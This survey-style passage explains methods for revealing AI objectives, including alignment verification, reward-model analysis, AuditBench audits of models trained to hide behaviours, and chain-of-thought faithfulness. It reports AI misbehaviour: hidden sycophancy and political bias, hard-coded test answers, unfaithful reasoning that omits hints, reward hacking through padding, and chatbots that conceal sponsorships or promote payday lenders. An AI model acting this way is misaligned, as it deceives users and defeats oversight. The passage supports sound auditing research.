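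They tested the result on a five-by-five grid whose squares were worth between −1 and +1. In one version, the values fell off smoothly from a single best square, and in the other they were random. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions, rather than the values themselves. They then ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could find and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. To separate the effects of detail and accuracy, the researchers also made maps that grouped the squares badly, for example into vertical strips that had little to do with their value.

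Fifty-one people took part, and the analysis left out six who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. The researchers measured a map's distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts a square's value from its region. Understanding fell as distortion rose. Distortion's correlation with the feature score was −0.97 on the smooth grid and −0.83 on the random one, and its correlation with the path score was −0.63 and −0.68. More detailed maps increased workload clearly on the random grid (a correlation of 0.53) but not reliably on the smooth one (0.23), though the effect was significant across both grids combined. When regions were badly drawn, extra detail therefore made the map more work to read without telling people much about the reward.

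In a second experiment with 47 people, the reward depended on the colour of samples that participants collected along a path. Lower distortion was again associated with better feature scores, but not significantly with the quality of the path. The heat map showed colours in one chart and the task was in another, so participants had to apply what they had learned from one to the other. People can evidently learn what a robot is rewarded for and still fail to work out where it will go.

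These participants were trying to understand the robot's reward function and had no stake in what it contained. The experiments measured whether an explanation conveyed the objective, which is necessary for noticing a mismatch but isn't the same as noticing one. The high scores for abstractions should also be interpreted cautiously, because a grouping that keeps the reward roughly right can hide the small difference in weights that sends the delivery robot down route A.

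### A driving test for values

A person who wants to know whether the robot is safe to send out may not need to understand its whole reward function. A well-chosen question can be enough. When B is closed, C beats A only if

w₁ + 9w₂ > 10w₁ + 2w₂, that is, −9w₁ + 7w₂ > 0,

where w₁ is the weight on time and w₂ the weight on hazard. The left-hand side of the second inequality is 0.6 for the person and −0.2 for the robot. If the weights add up to 1, C wins only when the weight on time is below 0.4375. Asking the robot to choose between A and C therefore exposes the mismatch immediately, even though the weights differ by only 0.05.

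In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into a general method, which they compare to a driving test that a person could give to any robot. They define a robot as exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the person's. The two functions need not be equal, since doubling all the weights, for instance, doesn't change which policies are best.

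Each comparison like the one between A and C divides the space of possible weights in two, and the weights that give the right answer lie on one side, called a half-space. With all three routes open, B beats A if the weight on time is below 0.5 and beats C if it is above 0.375. Any robot with a weight between those limits takes B, including the one with 0.45.

A robot with a weight exactly at the 0.5 limit gives A and B the same total, so it might take A, which the person scores at only 5.2. A robot whose weights are all zero has no preference between routes, so it might take B by chance. Ng and Russell had earlier described the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and that set includes both of these cases. Brown and colleagues define a stricter one, the aligned reward set, which contains only reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the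 person too. In the example, this means replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" in each comparison.

A robot that plans many steps ahead needs more comparisons. In every state, the method compares an action that is best for the person with one that is not. It calculates the feature totals that each action would lead to, counting later steps for less, and subtracts the second action's totals from the first's. Each difference is one row of a matrix Δ. A robot with weights w′ passes if every entry of Δw′ is above zero. Many rows are redundant, and removing them makes the test short. The tester builds the test only once and can then give it to any number of robots.

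How many questions it takes depends on what the robot can answer:

- If it can report its weights, one question is enough.
- If it can only report the reward for particular states, the tester needs at most as many answers as there are features, and can solve for the weights.
- If it can only choose between two courses of action, the tester can still build a test that guarantees alignment. In a small island world with a reward of 50 for the goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for water, two such choices settled the matter.
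- If the tester can only see which action it takes in a given state, no test gives certainty, because it might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues tried three rules of thumb for picking the states, and the best was nearly always right in random grid worlds.

The guarantee covers only the environment the test was built for. A test for the open road network compares B with A and B with C, and the delivery robot passes it. To cover the day of the roadworks, the tester must also compare A with C, which narrows the acceptable weight on time to between 0.375 and 0.4375. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to check a robot across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and reward function, even if the available actions or their effects differ. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's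 entire policy in each, which nobody can do with a real city.

The proofs also hold only if the robot always picks what scores highest under some reward function and its answers come from that same function. To use the exact tests, a person must also know their own weights, and few people could say whether they value time at 0.4 or 0.45. Brown and colleagues propose instead asking people for preferences between pairs of trajectories and building an approximate test from the answers. In a driving simulator, with a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 stated preferences. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. A test that misjudges more than a quarter of robots would not be much use for deciding which ones may drive, although the pilot was only a first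 attempt.

### When the person and the robot use different concepts

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the person's reward function and the robot's are weighted sums of the same features. The weighted sum is the less restrictive part, because a feature can itself be as complicated as a neural network's output. Shared features are harder to guarantee. If the delivery robot's hazard score counted cars but not cyclists, a robot with weights of exactly 0.4 and 0.6 would pass every question in the test and still ride through a crowded cycle lane. Brown and colleagues reply that newer robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person is telling them, and can ask about the missing one. They also expect the test to have some value when the features roughly match, and see the pilot study as tentative evidence of this.

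In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what people value, and are even able to value, depends on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation, so a robot that ignores those concepts will misread them. In their example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a local bakery to a fast-food chain. She could reach the bakery's courtyard by cutting through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes she knows everything about the streets concludes that she likes fast food.

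The same thing can happen on the delivery routes if the robot learns the person's weights by watching them, and the person takes C because they wrongly believe B is closed. If the robot assumes they know B is open, it infers that they prefer C to B and that their weight on time is therefore below 0.375, when it is actually 0.4. A robot that allowed for the mistaken belief would infer only that the weight is below 0.4375, which is correct.

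The standard method for learning a reward function from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates how probable each reward function R is given the path ζ that a person took, P(R | ζ), and assumes that the person planned with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ) instead, where T̃ is the person's own, possibly simplified, picture of what their actions will do. They show that the difference in performance between the two approaches can be as large as

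γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × (the largest error in the person's picture).

Here |R|max is the largest reward available and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards. The multiplier γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. In the worst case, a small misunderstanding could therefore matter a great deal in a long task.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods in mazes with blocks that contained "notches", easily overlooked squares that people could walk through. Some simulated walkers knew about the notches and some treated every block as solid. The hardest case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but could reach it without notches in only one of the three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

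They then asked 100 people to watch the same paths and say which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case 70% answered correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% did. The answers correlated more strongly with the joint method (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but across only four cases. The researchers had also told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, and had built the same possibility into the joint method. Outside a maze, observers aren't told what a person may have overlooked, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model could not handle the countless features of real settings.

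Their experiment was about an observer working out a person's concepts. Somebody checking a robot has to work out the robot's concepts instead, since "hazard: 0.55" means little until they know what it counts as a hazard. One way to compare concepts without a shared list of features is to ask both parties how similar various things are. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) used such judgements to measure how closely an agent's representation of the world matched people's. Agents with a closer match earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions, both while learning one person's values and when they faced new cases. Before asking the delivery robot about its routes, a person could ask whether it treats a cyclist more like a pedestrian or a parked car.

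## How can unstated objectives be found in language models and reward models?

The delivery robot had a short list of features and weights, so anyone who wanted to check its objective at least knew where to look. A language model instead uses billions of numbers to predict what comes next in a text, and no single number stands for a goal such as "be helpful" or "keep the user happy". A programmer who gives the model a task sees only what it writes.

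Developers may publish a description of how they want a model to behave, but they can't simply insert it into the model. Instead, they often show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and further training adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

### Rewards that nobody chose

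Training a reward model usually means making this penalty small:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer people preferred, y⁻ is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

The formula contains people's choices but not their reasons. Suppose people choose the more accurate answers, and these also tend to be longer. The reward model can reduce its penalty by rewarding length, and the language model may then learn to pad its answers. The health-care algorithm had a similar problem when it used cost in place of need, but its developers knew they were predicting cost, whereas nobody decides to reward length or documents it.

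Such biases are hard to remove. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), all of which earlier researchers had tried to fix. They also discovered biases related to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models.

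OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for the outputs with the creature words.

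The habit also grew in answers that did not use the Nerdy style, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the habit too. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to search for, but a tendency to agree with users slightly too often would have been much harder to spot because no single word identifies it.

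### Turning a reward into a list

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, a method that tries to write the missing list. It approximates the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) ≈ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y).

Each rᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model judge gives for one objective written in plain words, such as "increase factual accuracy". The weights w₁ to wₖ are the importance of each objective.

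The method builds the list one objective at a time by looking for rewards that the current list cannot explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list contains only "give more detail", with a weight of 0.8. A short answer that tells the user how to pick a lock gets 0.25 for detail, so the list predicts a reward of 0.2. If the actual reward is 0.6, the remaining 0.4 (the residual) must come from something else. Obj-Disco then works as follows:

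1. It draws 100 prompts at random and keeps the 25 on which the current list predicts the rewards worst. It averages the errors over several copies of the language model that the developers saved during training.
2. A second language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed from one saved copy to the next, three prompts at a time, and proposes objectives in short phrases. It also sees the existing list so that it can avoid repeats.
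3. The method tries adding each proposal to the list and selects the one that most reduces the error. It fits the weights on the earlier copies and measures the error on the last.
4. It checks that the selected objective is readable, meaning that other judges who see the description give similar scores. It also checks that the average score follows a simple trend over training, such as a steady rise or a rise that levels off. If either check fails, it discards the objective.
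5. It repeats these steps until the list is as long as the user wants.

The judges in the readability check are language models. When Chen and colleagues asked 15 people to score answers the same way, the correlation between the people's scores and the model's was 0.497, so the check only partly captures human understanding.

Chen and colleagues tested a finished list of objectives by training a new copy of the language model to pursue them, then dividing the true reward this copy earned by the true reward the original model earned. In some experiments, they built the reward from three known objectives, such as thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. In others, they used popular open-source reward models. The ratio was consistently above 90% for their method, but not for either of the two comparison methods.

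This result means that a short written list can largely replace the reward model in training, but not that the list contains 90% of the model's objectives. The list could omit an objective with a small weight without much effect on the total reward, even if that objective is the one a user would most want to know about.

Chen and colleagues found an objective like that in a safety case study, where they trained a language model with a reward model meant to promote helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco listed specific, clear advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08) as objectives. It found at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs. Asking a language model to list the objectives from a random sample never found one. Using a fixed list of 15 candidates found one in 44.1% of runs, and the difference from Obj-Disco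 could be due to chance.

A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore miss the problem about four times in ten. If runs are independent, three runs would all miss it about 7% of the time. The lists also vary between runs. Another run included both "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" and "amplify biased and prejudiced language usage", which would give a developer a rather different picture of the same training. But the method does not seem to find problems everywhere. After Chen and colleagues corrected the reward and retrained the model, ten further runs flagged nothing.

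They also tested whether people could learn an objective from examples. Obj-Disco illustrates each objective with a few prompts and shows how the model's answers changed during training. Twenty people saw four such examples and had to choose the right objective from four descriptions. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% when they saw random examples and 25% expected from guessing. The chosen examples helped, but people still usually picked the wrong objective. This was a hard test, because a developer would normally see the description as well. Still, it suggests that just reading a model's answers is a poor way to work out what training has rewarded.

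### Checking an explanation by editing the answer

An explanation of why a reward model prefers one answer can sound right and still have little to do with the model's scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each explanation by changing the answers. Suppose a reward model prefers answer A to answer B, and the explanation is that A is more direct. A language model rewrites B to be more direct and A to be less direct, and tries to keep everything else the same. If the explanation is right, B's score should go up and A's should go down.

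He and colleagues used the results of these checks to train language models to give better explanations. After training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both checks across three reward models, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of qualities. The rewriting may have caused some of the failures, since it is hard to make an answer friendlier without also making it longer.

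Applying the method to 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model revealed six habits that the model seemed to reward without any real gain in quality. These included padding, repeating the user's details and mentioning unrequested uses. Two others, using more assertive wording and adding precise statements of uncertainty, matter more to someone deciding whether to follow advice. In one example, the original answer predicts that a model's accuracy will be around 70%, and the rewritten version adds that the writer is 80–90% confident. Nothing in the prompt supports that confidence figure, so a language model that learns this habit will look better calibrated than it is.

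### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

Obj-Disco and RewardExplainer use a reward model's scores and don't look inside it. As a network processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are usually hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of recurring patterns:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … .

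Each dᵢ is a pattern, or feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present in this text. The vector b is constant. Training pushes the sum to match the original activations while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero. Researchers then try to name a feature, for example "uses bulleted lists", by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

This is particularly useful for reward models because many of them calculate the final score as a weighted sum of activations, w · h. Replacing h with the sum above gives

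score ≈ constant + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … .

The number w · dᵢ shows how much feature i raises or lowers the score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, calculates it for every feature, and *IR³* (2026) turns a similar breakdown into a "scorecard" for auditors. The result has the same form as the delivery robot's reward function. But someone still has to work out what each feature means, and *reward-lens* warns that the features leave a small part of the reward unexplained.

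A particular feature can be easier to find if researchers already suspect it exists. *SteerRM* (2026) looks for formatting biases by identifying the features that respond to differences in surface format or style between paired answers.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply sparse autoencoders one step earlier, to the human choices that reward models learn from. For each pair of answers, they break the difference between the two texts' embeddings into features, about four of which are active for any given pair. They use one language model to name each feature and another to test the name on new pairs. They then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

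In LMArena, a public website where users vote on answers, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, but voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In the HH-RLHF dataset, however, people preferred answers that did not go along with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may be training a reward model on contradictory values without knowing it.

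A third dataset shows how an objective can appear by accident. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the people who compared them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that these answers probably lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who care about it.

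The features accounted for about 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so a substantial part of what predicts people's choices has not been identified. In addition, no analysis of the votes can show which treatment of a subject people would prefer if both answers in every pair treat it the same way.

### Can an investigator find a hidden behaviour?

A language model may not learn exactly what its reward model scores, so researchers also examine the finished model. To compare tools for doing this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models had each behaviour; two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. The researchers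 also trained every model not to admit its behaviour, and did so more effectively in half of them.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a target model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only the target model's inputs and outputs. A helper model wrote many varied passages for the target model to continue, and the investigator read the results. When the investigator had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat.

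Other tools gave the investigator information from inside the model. One was a sparse autoencoder, and another was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in plain words. A third type, steering, changes the activations to push the model towards a certain kind of answer.

The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admission. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The hardest models to investigate were those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, where no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

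Some tools worked much better in particular cases than they did on average. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two of the tools that used only inputs and outputs.

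Sheshadri and colleagues also noticed that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it. Tools could also distract the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, partly because models confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator followed up on these false confessions.

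Even relevant evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. People who read the pneumonia model had the same difficulty with the asthma effect.

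### What would this mean for a person in a team?

The *AuditBench* investigator knew that the model had a hidden behaviour, and its only job was to find that behaviour. A doctor or programmer has other work to do and would first need a reason to be suspicious. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour leaves readable traces in the model, while an objective that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out.

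However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available, and people can bring knowledge that an AI investigator lacks. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier audit in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, though those teams were also looking for a problem. A small audit experiment also examined the decisions that follow an audit, but with simulated decision-makers.

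Most users could not run these tools. Obj-Disco needs copies of the model from several stages of training, which companies rarely share, and sparse autoencoders need access to the model's activations. A doctor who uses a commercial language model has only the chat window, and some behaviours may never appear there. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. Each group would see only the feedback meant for it, so it would have little reason to suspect anything. In practice, users have to rely on developers or outside auditors to look for hidden objectives and describe them clearly.

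People may also approve of a description that is no more accurate than another. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked 450 people to choose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films. A model estimated each person's preferences from 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw its estimates, written as phrases about qualities such as emotional depth or humour. One group could confirm or remove each estimate, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale.

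For the moral dilemmas, confirming or removing inferences made the model's predictions 4.5 percentage points more accurate, and changing their strength made them 2.3 points more accurate. For films, changing their strength added 2.6 points, but confirming or removing inferences brought no improvement. People who confirmed or removed inferences about films still preferred the summary that included their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate. They were judging a description of their own taste, which they presumably know far better than they know what a company's reward model favours.

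## Can a model's own account of its reasons reveal a conflict of objectives?

A user who has only the chat window can still ask a language model why it gave an answer. The model explains itself by writing more text, whereas software computes a SHAP display or a sparse autoencoder's list of features from the model's inputs, outputs or activations. The same training shaped both the model's explanation and its answer. If developers rewarded answers that users liked, they probably rewarded explanations that users liked as well.

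A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did so, even in simple arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its activations found that it partly relied on a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the stored pattern. The model had nothing to gain from that account. A shopping assistant whose operator earns a commission could likewise explain a recommendation by listing price, quality and delivery time, and leave out the commission.

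### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Barez and colleagues call this reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that was causally important to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. Faithful reasoning can leave out minor internal calculations.

A common test is to add a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a multiple-choice question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to a number that would produce 4.

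These rates vary with the test and the model. In a different experiment, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the written steps may be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for them, so leaving out a hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness. That distinction matters to researchers, but in both cases a user looking for a hidden influence won't find it in the written steps.

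A correct answer also does not show that the model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across the models and datasets it tested.

The difficulty of the task seems to matter more. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but it can be "performative" when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written steps to see whether they affect what follows, and also concludes that the role of the reasoning depends on difficulty. A model can choose between two flights without writing anything down, so the reasons it gives for that choice are weak evidence of what caused it.

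A planted hint is also easier for a model to report than an objective, because the hint is in the prompt. A tendency to agree with users, for example, comes from training, and the model may have no information about where it came from.

Many researchers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

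### What a biased adviser can convey

If a model's objective differed from the user's, an inaccurate report of its reasons might serve that objective better than an accurate one, even if the model could report them perfectly. Economists study this problem as cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs and the receiver cannot verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a sender knows something that the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

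For example, an adviser on an insurer's website knows how much cover a customer needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The customer knows only that every level is equally likely. The true need is ω, the amount the customer buys is a, and the adviser's bias is b. The customer's payoff is −(a − ω)², which is highest when a equals ω. The adviser's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², which is highest when the customer buys b more than they need.

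If b is 0.1 and customers take the adviser's figure at face value, the adviser will recommend 0.6 to a customer who needs 0.5. Customers who understood this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would do better to say 0.7, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the sender effectively reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

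With two intervals, the adviser's messages amount to "low" and "high". Let t be the cut between them. A customer who hears "low" buys the midpoint of the lower interval, t/2, and one who hears "high" buys (1 + t)/2. When the true need is exactly t, the adviser must be indifferent between the messages, so the adviser's ideal purchase, t + b, must lie halfway between those two amounts:

t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.5 − 2b.

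When b is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and customers buy 0.15 if they hear "low" and 0.65 if they hear "high". The adviser has no reason to deviate. For example, if a customer needs 0.2, the adviser wants the customer to buy 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so "low" is the better message. But a customer who needs 0.35 hears "high" and buys 0.65, nearly twice the right amount, although the adviser said nothing false.

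The same reasoning with more intervals makes each one 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, then N of them have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the adviser can use at most two. When b is 0.25, it reaches 1 even for two messages. At that value and above, the adviser conveys nothing, and the customer does just as well by ignoring the advice and buying 0.5.

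A message in this model can be any length, and reasons the customer can't check are just part of the message, so the adviser can't escape the limit by adding them.

The sender-receiver model fits a chat with an AI system poorly. It assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias, but users often don't know that an operator earns a commission or that training rewarded agreement. It also assumes a strategic sender who anticipates how the receiver will interpret each message, whereas a language model may just have learned a habit.

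*Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) notes that telling users about the bias, an obvious remedy, can backfire because the sender has a reason to exaggerate further once the receiver adjusts for a known bias. The paper cites earlier work in which revealing the bias always harms communication if the receiver was unsure of its direction.

Their own result is more encouraging. They show that an expert with information about at least two things can always convey something useful about the trade-offs between them, even with a strong incentive to exaggerate everything. This holds when the expert's preferences are common knowledge and do not depend on the facts. For instance, an investor who knows that an analyst gains more from promoting one stock can give less weight to praise for it and still learn from the analyst's comparison of the stocks.

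### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in the sender's role. Each model saw the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, using 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt. The receiver was a statistical program that learned which states the recorded messages went with.

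The table compares how much the messages revealed with the maximum the theory allows in equilibrium. A score of 1 means the message identifies which of 20 equal bands the state falls in, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it too often failed to follow the required format.

| Bias | Most messages possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
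|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts, as people also often do in laboratory versions of the game. They typically stated the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told the models to maximise their own payoff or to be honest.

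The exaggeration gained the models nothing because the statistical receiver learned to subtract the bias. But an insurance customer who needed 0.5 and didn't know about the commission would hear 0.6 and buy 0.6, the purchase that suits the adviser best. The messages are highly informative only to someone who knows the bias or has enough past cases to work it out.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could be strategically vague. They told each model how many intervals the equilibrium contained. The four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula. When the researchers gave an impossible number instead, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still named correct intervals with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of messages.

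The hint about intervals lowered the models' own payoffs in 29 of 32 comparisons, because the receiver had already learned to undo their exaggeration. The models therefore had no incentive to be vague, and the benchmark doesn't show what they would do if vagueness raised their payoffs.

### True statements and missing motives

Commercial assistants can face such a conflict. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is normally hidden from users, encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. They did so more often for users who seemed well off (64.1% on average)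 than for users who seemed poor (48.6%).

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but left out the sponsorship in 98% of cases. A user who checked the facts in such a reply would find no errors and no sign of the conflict of interest.

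The exact rate of concealment is uncertain because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and had several models judge the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o marked 33% of all replies as concealing a sponsorship, but an open-weight judge marked only 5%. The judges agreed much more on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight.

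Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials for each model and experiment. The best remedy they tested for users was a short request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero across the OpenAI models.

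The study's title attributes the improvement to the table, but the request that included the table also stated what the user wanted. A version without the table, which asked only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, so most of the improvement may have come from stating the objective. Asking the model to be loyal by acting as an independent travel adviser, without saying what the user cared about, was much less effective and left the rates at 20.1% and 16.5%.

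None of these requests revealed the sponsorship. They worked by reducing the motive's influence. They depend on the user having a simple goal, such as a low price, that the model can apply to a short list of options.

The worst results came from a different experiment, in which a user in financial distress asked for help and the operator's prompt told the model to promote payday lenders. The open-weight models mentioned a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. A check of 30 replies suggested that few of the mentions were warnings. The researchers did not try the comparison table here, and they argue that it would not help because someone in financial distress is unlikely to shop around. A table of lenders could also leave out the option of not borrowing.

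### Convincing explanations and wrong answers

People might still sense a problem when they read a model's reasons. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a simpler version of this skill, whether people can tell that an answer is wrong. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and the participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

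One group of 25 people saw only the model's answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers with either the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Explanations rated helpful | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
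| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |

For helpfulness, people rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, although a different model had written it afterward with no connection to how the first model reached the answer. The full reasoning, which was at least part of that process, scored lowest. People who saw the one-sided argument also accepted the most wrong answers.

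In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but they recognised more of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of people who saw arguments for and against. The study's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them therefore seems too harsh. The differences between groups are also small, given that each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers.

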